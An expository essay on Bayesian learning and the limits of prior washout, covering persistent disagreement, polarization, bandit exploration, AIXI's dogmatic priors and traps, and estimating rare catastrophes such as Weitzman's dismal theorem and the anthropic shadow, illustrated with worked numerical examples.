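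Lasting disagreement also doesn't require full support, because one unlikely way for the evidence to mislead is enough. Suppose both agents think that the rate is either 70% or 30% in each state. They give nine to one odds in favor of 70% if the subsidy works, and nine to one odds in favor of 30% if it does not. If 70% of studies report an effect, the likelihood ratio is 9, so Ida ends at about 0.99 and Jon at 0.50.

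Disagreement can last even when agents don't change their minds about which way the evidence points. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider agents for whom more reports of an effect never count against the subsidy. For some kinds of uncertainty, each of these agents still has a substantial probability of lasting disagreement as the uncertainty vanishes, though that probability is no longer close to one.

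How reasonable the assumption is depends on whether anyone can check the evidence against known answers. If Ida and Jon could see study results for many subsidies whose effects were already known, they would learn the rates in both states and the problem would disappear. Without such a check, the belief that the studies can't mislead is part of the prior, and reading more of the same studies won't test it.

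### Evidence that drives opinions apart

Shared evidence can also widen a disagreement. If Ida and Jon had both started with a probability of 0.5 for A, and the observed share had favoured A by three to one under her densities and B by three to one under his, her probability for A would have risen to 0.75 and his would have fallen to 0.25.

Agents who see the same evidence may never agree, even when none of them doubts it. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart imagine two polling experts and an election in which each of two parties has two candidates.

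| | Party 1, first candidate | Party 1, second candidate | Party 2, first candidate | Party 2, second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Second expert | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

The first expert gives Party 1 a 5/12 probability of winning the election, and the second gives it 7/12. They then learn that the first candidate of each party has won its primary. The first expert lowers the probability to 1/3, because this expert thinks Party 1 has chosen its weaker candidate and Party 2 its stronger one. The second expert thinks Party 1 has chosen the strongest candidate of all, and raises the probability to 2/3. In general, evidence moves two people further apart on a yes-or-no question when the person who starts with the lower probability of yes thinks the evidence is more likely if the answer is no, and the other thinks it is more likely if the answer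 is yes.

The election result will end the experts' dispute, but some divergence is permanent. In Danenberg's *Bayesian Polarization* (2025), one person gives the liberal policy a 5/8 probability of being best for the economy and the same for immigration, while another gives it 3/8 on each issue. Both then learn that the right answers are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which. The first person's probabilities rise to 3/4 and the second's fall to 1/4 on both issues. Further signals of the same kind can't bring their beliefs back together. Danenberg shows that such polarization can last only if at least one alternative to the truth fits the data equally well.

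Nielsen and Stewart also prove a general result about the long run, for agents who will eventually observe everything they have opinions about. It concerns cases where absolute continuity fails, unlike the case of Ida and Jon, whose forecasts satisfied it. Any agent's prior P splits into two parts relative to another agent's prior Q. One part, with weight δ, is absolutely continuous with respect to Q. The other, with weight 1 − δ, gives probability 1 to an event that has probability 0 under Q. If the second agent can condition on any finite evidence that the first thinks possible, the first must give probability δ to their opinions merging and probability 1 − δ to the total variation distance between their opinions rising to its maximum of 1.

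Kim gives probability one half to a coin being exactly fair and spreads the rest evenly over all the chances from 0 to 1, as Ada does with her whole prior. Here δ is one half. If the coin is fair, the distance between their beliefs goes to 1, although both of their forecasts for the next toss approach 0.5.

### How much agreement merging presupposes

Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality doesn't require absolute continuity. In a large enough space of possibilities, there is no prior with respect to which all others are absolutely continuous, so anyone who required it would have to choose whose prior sets the standard. Two priors can also fail the condition because one gives an event a probability of one in a million and the other gives it zero.

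Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, show how strong a condition absolute continuity is by proving the Blackwell–Dubins theorem with bets. Suppose one agent is certain that a coin's chance of heads is 0.5 and another is certain that it is 0.6. The first agrees to pay the second $9 on heads and receive $11 on tails, so each expects to win $1 a toss. Each is also certain that their winnings will average $1 a toss over endless tosses, which the other considers impossible. Miller and Sanchirico show how to construct such bets from any disagreement that keeps recurring by at least some fixed amount. Absolute continuity rules out one agent being certain of something the other considers impossible, so it also rules out the disagreement. On their view, assuming absolute continuity already assumes most of the agreement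 that the theorem is supposed to explain.

Their later paper, *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997), shows that if two agents' priors are drawn at random, under a broad definition of random drawing, then with probability one the agents have no chance of coming to agree even about the next observation. For example, a prior can be built by picking a number between 0 and 1 at random for every possible finite record of coin tosses, and using it as the probability that the next toss is heads. If two agents' priors are built separately in this way, their probabilities of heads differ by a third on average after any record, however long.

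Such agents learn nothing from experience, since their forecast after 1,000 tosses is unrelated to how those tosses fell. The theorem doesn't cover a population like Ada and Ben, whose forecasts all approach the observed share of heads, but it does undermine the idea that forecasts merge unless something peculiar prevents it. Ada and Ben eventually agree because, before seeing any tosses, both assumed the tosses were interchangeable and neither ruled out any value for the chance of heads.

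They also have to be certain of what they saw. Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, studies agents whose evidence shifts their probabilities without making anything certain. Their opinions still merge for some evidence of this kind, which he calls solid, but generally not for evidence he calls fluid. When reports pass from person to person, even people with a common prior may not come to agree. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) describes a network so well connected that everyone would learn the truth if they knew how often messages change in transmission. If they are slightly uncertain about that rate, people near the original sources still learn the truth, but those far enough away barely change their minds.

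## Agents who stop collecting evidence

Ida and Jon could not affect which studies reached them. Most agents have more control over their evidence. A shopkeeper sees how customers react to the price on the label but not how they would have reacted to a different price, and patients learn about the treatments they take but not the ones they refuse. The convergence theorems don't imply that an agent will collect the data that would correct its beliefs, and given those beliefs, it can have good reasons not to.

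### One trial that never happens

Suppose Lena chooses between two options in every round. The known option always gives a reward of 0.5. The other, which she has never tried, gives either always 1 or always 0, so a single trial would reveal which. She assigns probability p to its reward being 1. Her discount factor is g, so a reward t rounds from now counts gᵗ times as much as the same reward now.

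Keeping the known option forever is worth 0.5/(1 − g). If Lena tries the other one and it is good, she keeps it and gets 1/(1 − g). If it is bad, she gets nothing this round and then goes back to the known option. Multiplying everything by 1 − g, trying is better when

p + (1 − p) × g/2 > 1/2, or p > (1 − g)/(2 − g)

The threshold is 33% when g is 0.5, 9.1% when g is 0.9, and 1% when g is 0.99. Suppose g is 0.9, Lena's p is 5%, and a second agent, Max, starts with a p of 15%.

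| | Lena | Max |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of never trying | 5 | 5 |
| Expected value of trying now | 4.775 | 5.325 |
| What the agent does | Never tries | Tries once |
| Total if the untried option is good | 5 | 10 |
| Total if the untried option is bad | 5 | 4.5 |

Lena never learns whether the untried option is good, because the known option pays 0.5 either way. Her probability stays at 5%, so she makes the same choice in every round. She predicts her own observations perfectly from the first round, and Max would predict them equally well, so the two already agree about what she will observe. If the untried option is good, they will still act differently forever.

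The result is much the same with a fixed number of rounds and no discounting. With n rounds left, trying is worthwhile if p exceeds 1/(n + 1), which is 9.1% for 10 rounds and 1% for 100. With one round left, the threshold is one half because the agent has no later round in which to use what it learns. The threshold rises as the rounds run out, so an agent that declines at the start declines to the end.

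Whether Lena is making a mistake depends on how accurate her estimate is. Suppose she faces 100 unrelated options. If five are good, she would gain 5 on each good one and lose 0.5 on each of the others by trying them all, a net loss of 22.5. If 15 are good, she would come out 32.5 ahead. But she tries none of them, so she never finds out which is true. If she had thought the options had something in common, she would have treated one trial as evidence about the rest, and might have decided it was worth making.

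### Shops that settle on the wrong price

When trials give noisy results, an agent can start experimenting and still stop too soon. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied this idea to shops. A two-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice between two options with uncertain payoffs. Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, explain that a seller who doesn't know the demand for a product often faces this kind of problem. The best policy is to experiment with prices, but because experiments cost money, the seller may never learn the demand completely.

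Suppose every customer of Nora's shop will pay 50 cents for a product, and some would pay $1. Nora thinks the share who would pay $1 is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, and she discounts future revenue by a factor of 0.9 per customer. She learns nothing by charging 50 cents, because everyone buys. When she charges $1, each sale multiplies her odds that the share is 60% by 1.5, and each refusal divides them by 1.5.

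The seller's best policy is to charge $1 until refusals outnumber sales by two, and 50 cents from then on. If the first customer refuses, she expects to earn only 48 cents from the next one at $1, but the information is worth the two cents she gives up. Once refusals lead by two, she expects only 46 cents at $1, and the information is no longer worth the four cents she would give up.

If 60% of customers would in fact pay $1, the probability that refusals will at some point outnumber purchases by two is (2/3)², or 44%. If that happens, Nora charges the worse price from then on. Two shops with identical owners and demand can charge different prices forever because their first few customers behaved differently.

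The prior affects how often an agent abandons the better price. Omar discounts as Nora does but starts with odds of three to one on 60%. He gives up only when refusals lead by five, so he abandons the better price with a probability of 13%. Patience also makes this mistake less likely. With a discount factor of 0.99, Nora would wait until refusals led by six, and her probability of making it would fall to 9%.

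Whether a seller experiments also depends on how firmly she holds her opinion. Loginova and Taylor work out a version in which only two customers arrive, one after the other. Suppose every customer would pay 53 cents, and two sellers both expect half of all customers to pay $1. The first seller has a uniform prior over the share who would pay $1. A sale at that price would raise her expected share to two thirds, making $1 the better price for the second customer, so she tries $1 on the first. The second seller has a Beta(10,10) prior. A sale at $1 would raise his expected share to only 0.524, which is too low to change his next price, so he charges both customers 53 cents and learns nothing about the share.

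Loginova and Taylor also consider a single repeat customer, who may refuse a high price to hide a willingness to pay it. The seller then often does best by posting prices from which it learns nothing about demand.

Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied the general problem of an agent that discounts the future and can give up reward now for information. Under general conditions, the agent's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth. They converge by Doob's martingale argument, which holds whatever acts the agent chooses. To converge to the truth, the agent also needs data that identify the parameter, and it may have stopped taking the only acts that produce such data.

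Beliefs can therefore stop changing when the best act produces results that all the remaining hypotheses predict equally well. This happens at Lena's 5% and at the 31% that Nora gives to the higher share when she stops charging $1. Easley and Kiefer found that complete learning is optimal in other problems. For example, Nora would keep learning at either price if the share of customers willing to pay $1 also affected how many bought at 50 cents.

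### The index that says when to stop

Bandit problems with independent options have an exact rule for how long to keep experimenting. John Gittins showed that an agent can score each option separately and always choose the one with the highest score. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes this as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

For Lena's untried option, the index is the sure payment per round that would leave her indifferent between taking that payment forever and trying the option first. It equals

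p / (1 − g + gp)

With g = 0.9, the index is 0.345 for Lena and 0.638 for Max. Both are far above the option's expected payoff in the first round, 0.05 for Lena and 0.15 for Max, because a success would also be worth having in every later round. Only Max's index exceeds the 0.5 that the known option pays.

An option's index changes only when the agent tries that option. If the index of the option in use stays above all the others, the agent never goes back to them, however little it knows about them. Lena has accounted for the value of information, which the index includes, but it is too small to justify trying another option.

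Scully and Terenin illustrate the rule with Pandora's box, a problem in which an agent pays to open boxes and may keep one prize. The agent has already found a prize of 10, and opening either of two other boxes costs 1. The first contains 14 with probability one half, the second contains 18 with probability one fifth, and each is otherwise empty. A box's index is the prize in hand above which opening the box is no longer worthwhile, which is 12 for the first box and 13 for the second. The agent should open the second box first because its index is higher, even though the first offers a larger expected net gain from a single opening, 1 against 0.6. If it finds the 18, it stops without opening the first box.

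The index depends on the agent's prior. An agent that gave the 18 a probability of one tenth would calculate an index of 8 for the second box. Since 8 is less than the 10 it already has, it would leave the second box closed whatever it found in the first.

### An agent that rules out almost nothing

Bandits are simple environments because the options an agent leaves alone don't change. In general, an action can change everything that follows. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised agent for this case. In each round it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its prior gives positive weight to every computable environment, much as Solomonoff's prior does for sequences, and it picks the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No program can compute AIXI exactly, but it is a useful test of washout because the usual complaint,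 that the prior excluded the truth, hardly applies.

AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it generally doesn't learn the value of actions it doesn't take. They prove that, as a result, the prior can determine AIXI's behaviour.

Leike and Hutter's theorem applies to any computable policy π, any prior of AIXI's kind, and any ε above zero. For each such choice, there is another prior, also with positive weight on every computable environment, under which AIXI sticks to π for as long as it expects π to earn more than ε per round, on a discounted average. They call this a dogmatic prior.

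1. Let ξ be the original mixture of all computable environments. Define a new environment, ν, that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, it gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.
2. Mix ν and ξ in the proportion 1 to ε, so that ν has probability 1/(1 + ε).
3. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability. The posterior probability of ν therefore never moves. A departure from π earns nothing if ν is right and at most 1 per round otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

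If ε is 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell, so it obeys a policy that earns 0.02 per round even if another would earn 1. The prior can be less extreme when the policy earns more. If the expected reward from π is always above 0.5, a probability of just over one half for hell is enough to keep the agent obeying.

It follows that for any computable policy, some prior of this kind makes AIXI imitate it and earn almost exactly what it would earn in every environment. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent rewarded for each digit of a sequence it predicts correctly. With the wrong prior, AIXI gets only every third digit right, which is worse than guessing. An agent that cared only about the next reward would do well at the same task, because it would ignore any threat of later punishment. Lena, by contrast, would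 have experimented if she had cared more about the future.

Leike and Hutter describe these priors as unlucky or adversarial choices, and nobody would write one down by accident, but excluding them by a general rule is harder. AIXI's prior depends on the programming language used to measure the simplicity of environments. For pure prediction, the choice of language matters little, because changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors on a computable sequence, but there is no such limit for AIXI. Requiring the language to be close to a standard one is not enough alone to exclude dogmatic priors. By Leike's calculation, with ε = 0.01, a program for the standard language needs only seven extra bits to run in the dogmatic one, and translation the other way is also short if π is simple.

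### When the current policy is good enough

A better prior would prevent dogmatism, but it would not make AIXI asymptotically optimal. A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment under consideration, its expected future reward approaches the best that any policy could achieve from that point. Laurent Orseau proved that no agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments has this property.

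Leike's version of the proof uses an environment μ much like Lena's problem. One action gives a reward of 0.5 in every round. The other starts an expedition without rewards that lasts for the agent's effective horizon, the part of the future that still matters after discounting. The expedition gets longer as the agent gets older, so that rewards after the agent returns count for less and less.

Suppose the agent left to explore infinitely many times. It learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so it would eventually expect almost no reward each time it left. But its probability for μ never falls below the prior value w, because μ is the true environment and predicts every observation with certainty. The agent could therefore expect at least w/2 by staying where it was. Leaving would then not maximise its expected reward, so the agent must eventually stop exploring for good.

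A second environment is identical to μ up to that point, but from then on the expedition leads to a reward of 1 in every round. The agent's observations are the same in both environments, so it behaves the same way and earns 0.5 forever when it could earn nearly 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". Unlike Lena, the agent may have explored many times. It fails because it stops checking before the world changes, and any rule for stopping would have the same weakness.

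The agent can do well if its prior covers a narrower class of environments. A Markov decision process is an environment in which the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation and action. It is ergodic, roughly, if the agent can always reach any state from any other. Hutter proved that an agent whose prior covers only finite ergodic Markov decision processes is asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows without limit.

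Exploring such a process to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of rounds. As the horizon lengthens, that number shrinks toward zero as a share of the future the agent cares about, so the agent loses almost nothing by exploring from scratch. Lena's case works the same way. A discount factor g gives her the same threshold as 1/(1 − g) undiscounted rounds, and at 5% she would try the other option once 1/(1 − g) passed 19.

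With a constant discount factor of 0.9, rewards more than 44 rounds away make up less than 1% of the total, however old the agent is. Leike notes that when the horizon is bounded in this way, a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in ergodic processes.

Recent work on universal agents leaves a similar gap. AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that see themselves as part of it and predict both their observations and their own actions. If such an agent gives positive prior probability to the universe it is in, its predictions converge to the true probabilities. When several of these agents interact, their behaviour approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is close to the best response to its own beliefs.

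Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that no agent takes. For example, two copies of an agent might repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect. If both always defect, they learn to predict each other's defections perfectly, but neither tests its beliefs about what the other would do if it cooperated. Meulemans and colleagues also define a stricter equilibrium that accounts for how similar the agents actually are, but their general guarantee is for the subjective equilibrium.

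### What more exploration costs

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would choose to. *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* (Easley and Kiefer, 1989) shows that an agent can always learn every identified parameter by following some policy whose expected value is arbitrarily close to the optimum. Other policies with nearly the same expected value can have very different long-run results.

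If Lena tries the unknown option at once, her expected total falls from 5 to 4.775. If she plans instead to try it after 50 rounds, discounting shrinks the expected loss to about 0.001, and she still learns the truth. But once those rounds have passed, trying it would again lower her expected total from that point on by 0.225, so she will skip it unless someone binds her to the plan.

Thompson sampling builds exploration into how the agent chooses actions. The agent draws an environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, then draws again. Leike proves that if the agent's prior gives positive weight to every environment in a countable class, this policy is asymptotically optimal in mean. This means that in each of those environments, the expected gap between the agent's future reward and the best possible future reward tends to zero.

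The true environment keeps some posterior probability, so the agent still draws it from time to time and acts on it. When the agent draws an environment that is too optimistic, it gets less reward than it expected and learns from that. It may learn nothing from one that is too pessimistic, but when it later draws a better environment, it will find that more reward was available.

If Lena drew a new hypothesis every round, she would act on the hopeful one in 5% of rounds until she had tried the option, which would take about 20 rounds on average. By her own estimate, she would lose about 0.08 out of 5 with this policy. In other problems the loss is much larger. Leike describes a bandit whose first option yields slightly less than 1, while exactly one of n others yields 1 and the rest yield nothing. With n = 100, g = 0.9 and a first option that yields 0.99, the agent that maximises expected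 reward takes the first option every time. Thompson sampling never takes it, because it isn't the best option in any environment the agent could draw, and instead tries the others until it finds the one that yields 1. That takes about 50 rounds on average, and even without discounting, the agent then needs almost 5,000 more to make up the loss at 0.01 per round.

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, found a similar delay in simulations. The agents moved around a ten-by-ten grid looking for a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. In 50 runs, the Thompson sampling agent never found it in the first 50 rounds, and it took far longer to get started than an approximation to the agent that maximises expected reward. It still did better than Q-learning with random exploration, a standard method.

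Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent normally maximises expected reward, but explores for an entire effective horizon whenever it expects to learn enough by doing so. If the horizon grows slowly enough compared with the agent's age, the average gap between its future reward and the best possible one tends to zero.

These guarantees hold even if the agent's estimates are wrong, so they suit someone who distrusts its prior. But they apply only in the limit, so an agent could waste any finite number of rounds and still be asymptotically optimal. Leike notes the tension between this standard and discounting, which gives more weight to earlier rounds. At the outset, Lena gives less than 1% of the total weight to everything after round 44. She has little reason to accept a sure loss now for a guarantee about the distant future unless she doubts her own 5%, in which case a subjectivist would tell her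 to change it.

### Traps

All these remedies assume that the agent can recover from a failed trial. Suppose a failed trial left Lena with nothing in every later round. Trying would then be worth p/(1 − g) and not trying 0.5/(1 − g), so she should try only if p exceeds one half, whatever her discount factor. Patience lowered the threshold earlier because she could go back to the known option after a failure. Max, at 15%, would now decline, just as Lena would.

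Thompson sampling would still make Lena try sooner or later. By her estimate, following it would now reduce her expected total from 5 to about 3.4 and have a 95% chance of ending in ruin. It would also eventually make an agent with the dogmatic prior deviate from π, since with ε = 0.01 the agent would ignore the threat of hell on roughly one draw in a hundred. If the threat was real, the agent could not then recover.

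Leike gives an example in which every policy risks losing all future reward. In one environment, action A leads to a reward of 0 forever and action B to a reward of 1 forever. In the other environment, the two are swapped. Whichever action the agent takes in the first round, it loses everything in one of the environments. It has only its prior to guide that choice, and no later evidence can help if it chooses wrong.

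Asymptotic optimality does not protect an agent from traps. Once an agent is in a trap, all its actions are equally bad, so any action it takes counts as optimal. An agent must even enter every possible trap to be asymptotically optimal in every environment, because one of them might contain the highest reward. Leike, who credits the formulation to Toby Ord, concludes that an agent in such environments either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal.

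Leike therefore assumes that the environment is recoverable. An environment is recoverable if an agent that behaves as badly as possible until some round, then switches to the best policy, can expect nearly the same future reward as one that followed the best policy all along, with the difference vanishing as that round gets later. If the environment is recoverable and the effective horizon grows slowly enough, Thompson sampling's average loss per round, compared with the best policy, tends to zero. But an agent may be unable to test whether an environment is recoverable without risking a mistake it can't undo, in which case it has to rely on its prior.

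## Rare events and decisions made only once

To learn how often rare events such as supervolcano eruptions or banking collapses happen, an agent has to wait for them, and it may have to make a decision before one occurs. It can't learn their frequency through its own actions, whereas an agent facing a trap can learn what it needs to know by risking ruin.

### An event that has not happened yet

Petra and Quinn are estimating the yearly rate r of a disaster that strikes at random. Each has a Gamma(a, b) prior, whose density is proportional to rᵃ⁻¹e⁻ᵇʳ. The probability of a year without a disaster is e⁻ʳ, so n such years multiply the density by e⁻ⁿʳ. The posterior is Gamma(a, b + n), with a mean of a/(b + n).

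The prior works like a record of *a* disasters in *b* years. Each year without a disaster adds 1 to *b* and doesn't change *a*. Petra and Quinn both start with *b* at 100, but Petra sets *a* at 1 and Quinn sets it at 0.1. Protection costs 1 per year, and without it a disaster would cost 5,000.

| Quiet years | Petra's expected rate | Quinn's expected rate | Petra's expected yearly loss | Quinn's expected yearly loss | Who buys protection |
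|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 50 | 5 | Both |
| 1,000 | 0.00091 | 0.000091 | 4.5 | 0.45 | Petra |
| 10,000 | 0.000099 | 0.0000099 | 0.5 | 0.05 | Neither |

While nothing happens, Petra's estimate stays ten times Quinn's. Quinn stops buying protection after 400 quiet years and Petra after 4,900. If the loss were 50,000, they would stop after 4,900 and 49,900 years.

After 1,000 years, the prior's weight in each estimate is 9%, the same as in Ben's estimate after 1,000 tosses. But the other 91% is on an observed rate of zero, which adds nothing, so the estimate's whole value comes from the prior. Checking their forecasts would not distinguish between them either, since both give the next year a better than 99.9% chance of being quiet.

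A thousand years without a disaster are weak evidence about which small annual rate is correct. Such a run has a probability of 90% if the rate is 1 in 10,000 and 99% if it is 1 in 100,000, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. The convergence theorems still hold, because a disaster with a positive rate will eventually happen repeatedly. The agent learns slowly because the informative observations are very far apart, not because the model has too many unknowns, since it has only one.

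### Unknown risk and the price of safety

In *A Unified Bayesian Theory of Equity "Puzzles"* (2005), the economist Martin Weitzman used uncertainty about rare events to explain why shares have returned so much more than safe assets. He published a version of the argument in 2007. Over about a century, American shares returned roughly 7% a year after inflation and short-term government bills roughly 1%. In the standard model, the gap should equal investors' risk aversion multiplied by the variance of consumption growth. With a risk aversion of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the predicted gap is 0.08 percentage points, about a seventy-fifth of the actual gap.

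This calculation treats the standard deviation as known, so investors' forecast of growth is a normal distribution. But investors have to estimate the standard deviation, and under a standard prior their forecast becomes a Student-t distribution, which has the polynomial tails that kept Jon from agreeing with Ida.

After 50 observations, the Student-t distribution makes a fall of more than ten standard deviations about ten billion times as probable as the normal distribution does. After 500 observations, that factor is about 90, but for a fall of more than forty standard deviations it is still above 10¹⁹⁰. More data correct the forecast at any given distance from the centre, but however many observations there are, the forecast has barely been corrected at some greater distance. Weitzman describes this as a risk that comes from the prior and does not shrink uniformly to zero. One number in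 the prior sets the size of this risk, and a single value of that number nearly reproduces the return on shares, the return on bills and the volatility of the stock market.

Bakshi and Skoulakis (2010), in *Do subjective expectations explain asset pricing puzzles?*, built a version of the model with realistic priors and finite prices. They found that it matches the historical returns only if investors are implausibly unsure about volatility, which counts against Weitzman's explanation of the returns. They also found that the implausible and realistic priors have opposite implications for asset prices but imply almost the same probability of a consumption disaster. A long record of disasters would therefore do little to help an investor choose between them.

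### The dismal theorem

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) applies the same reasoning to a larger loss. Let y be the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, after damage from climate change. Its standard deviation s is unknown and has a prior density proportional to 1/sᵏ. After n observations, the density of a very low y falls off like 1/|y|ⁿ⁺ᵏ, so the prior counts as k extra observations.

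An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. With a risk aversion of 2, its value is proportional to 1/C², where C is consumption, so it grows exponentially as y falls. The probability of such low values shrinks only as a power of y, so the expected value of an extra unit in the future is infinite, however large n and k are.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a lower bound on consumption and ties it to the value society places on its own survival. His dismal theorem is that, for any given n and k, the expected value grows without limit as this bound approaches zero.

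Suppose n + k is 11. As consumption falls from a thousandth of today's level to a millionth, an extra unit becomes a million times as valuable, while outcomes that bad become only about a thousand times less likely. If n + k is 101, they become about 10³⁰ times less likely over the same range, and the value of an extra unit doesn't rise faster than the probability falls until consumption is around 10⁻²² of today's level. For any fixed floor, enough data bring the expected value to its true level, so in that sense the prior stops mattering. But the amount of data needed depends on the floor, and the agent doesn't learn where the floor is from observing ordinary years.

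Let q be the probability of a catastrophe that would end civilisation, and v the value of survival as a multiple of present consumption. With a risk aversion of 2, society would give up this share of its consumption to remove the risk:

vq / (1 + vq)

In Weitzman's example, v is 1,000 and the probability of catastrophe, q, is 0.005, so someone would give up 83%. They would give up 33% if their prior probability of catastrophe were ten times lower, or if they accepted the 0.005 but set v at 100.

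### Replies to Weitzman

William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, showed that a fat tail isn't enough to produce an infinite expected loss. If the probability density of consumption c near zero is proportional to cᵐ and utility is −c¹⁻ᴬ, where A is risk aversion, then expected utility is finite when m + 2 − A is above zero. For example, it is finite when A is 2.5 and m is 1.5, but infinite when A is 3.5 and m is 1. This tail is much thinner than Weitzman's because the power law applies to consumption rather than to its logarithm.

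Nordhaus also doubts that near-zero consumption is infinitely bad. If it were, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of a collision were 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Another objection is that choosing a policy requires comparing outcomes with and without it. If no available policy could prevent the worst outcomes, they are the same either way and don't affect the choice, however much they lower expected utility.

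These points remove the infinity, but much of the dependence on the prior remains. Weitzman had already noted that the answer is finite if the prior gives very large values of s little enough probability. The answer then depends on how the prior treats those values, which the data barely affect. Weitzman (2011) said he was more committed to these basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

How much the tail matters in practice varies with the problem. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) used a simulation model with fat-tailed distributions for climate sensitivity and economic damage. Its estimates of welfare depended strongly on the tails, but under some plausible assumptions the weight given to future generations still mattered. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that no universal rule determines when ordinary cost–benefit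 analysis applies.

### What one disaster does to beliefs

A single disaster reduces the ratio between Petra's and Quinn's expected rates more than any number of quiet years would. If one strikes in the 1,000 years, Petra's expected rate rises to 0.0018 and Quinn's to 0.0010. The ratio drops from 10 to 1.8, and both buy protection. With ten disasters, the ratio would be 1.09.

It also changes their beliefs for a very long time. Quinn's estimate rises elevenfold and would take another 11,000 quiet years to return to its earlier value. Petra was less surprised, so her estimate would take 1,100 quiet years to return.

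Kozlowski, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran (2020), in *The Tail That Wags the Economy*, use this asymmetry to explain why American output stayed below its earlier trend after the recession of 2008. The people in their model don't know how likely shocks of each size are, so they estimate the whole distribution from past data. An extreme shock raises their estimate of how likely such shocks are, and the ordinary years that follow contain little evidence to lower it. The higher estimate and its effects on the economy therefore outlast the shock. In *The Tail That Keeps the Riskless Rate Low*, the same economists argue that a lasting fear of another such recession raised demand for safe assets and held down the interest on them.

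On this account, people with the same model of the economy will hold different beliefs if only one of them has a disaster in their data. They would agree if they pooled their data, but people don't always give old data full weight. Nagel and Xu (2019), in *Asset Pricing with Fading Memory*, start from evidence that people's economic expectations reflect what they have lived through, and study asset prices when memory of past growth fades. If each year's data lost 2% of its weight every year, all past data together would never count for more than 50 years' worth. The theorems require evidence to accumulate without limit, which it would not do in this case, and a disaster that comes once in several centuries would usually be missing from what people remember.

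### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Some disasters would kill everyone who might have recorded them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate the risk of such disasters from past frequencies will systematically underestimate it, because observers can exist only where the disasters haven't happened.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, examines their main example. In each generation a supervolcano erupts with probability P, and life survives an eruption with probability Q. Let P be 0.5 and Q be 0.1. Among histories in which life survives, eruptions occur in a share

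PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11

of generations. The true probability is 5.5 times as high as the frequency that survivors find in their geological record.

It seems to follow that survivors who find a frequency of 1/11 should multiply it by 5.5. Thomas replies that this leaves out the evidence of survival itself. Suppose scientists know Q and find ten eruptions in 110 generations. The probability of that particular history, with everyone surviving, is

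(PQ)¹⁰ × (1 − P)¹⁰⁰

The factor Q¹⁰ is the same for every value of P, so it cancels in Bayes' theorem. The remaining factor is the likelihood for a coin that lands heads ten times in 110 tosses, which peaks at 1/11.

Two large, opposing effects produce this simple result. Given that life survived, ten eruptions favour a P of 0.5 over a P of 1/11 by about 840,000 to one. But survival for 110 generations is about 3 × 10²⁴ times as probable if P is 1/11 as it is if P is 0.5. Anyone who counts only the first effect will greatly overestimate the risk.

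The dispute is about whether people may count their own survival as evidence. An analogy with a fishing net suggests that they may not. A net with six-inch holes catches only big fish, so its catch is not evidence of how many small ones there are. Thomas answers that this depends on why the net has holes that size. If somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, the existence of a 110th generation is evidence that eruptions are rare.

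Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and whose existence never depended on its volcanoes. Because the Martian could have found that life on Earth had ended, it should clearly treat life's survival as evidence of a low rate. The scientists on Earth know the same facts about the planet's history. The only other thing they know is that they are the ones living there, and Thomas sees no reason why this should affect P.

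This argument rests on a contested view about evidence of who one is. If someone knows only that they are a person in a world with either 10 people or 100, learning that they are one particular person favours the smaller world by ten to one. The same reasoning would favour higher eruption rates, since these lead to fewer people. Thomas rejects it for ordinary cases and holds that people should match their probabilities to known chances, regardless of what someone with no idea who they are should conclude. A reader who disagrees could still find some effect of selection, but not because a fatal eruption would have been unobservable.

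If Thomas is right, humanity's survival counts as evidence in the same way as any other run of years without a catastrophe. It rules out high extinction rates but leaves the choice among low ones mostly to the prior. Thomas considers a 2019 estimate of natural extinction risk by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, which starts from humanity's roughly 200,000 years of existence. That record supports a yearly extinction rate of 1 in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a rate of 7 in 100,000, but it favours 1 in 10 million over 1 in a million by a factor of only 1.2.

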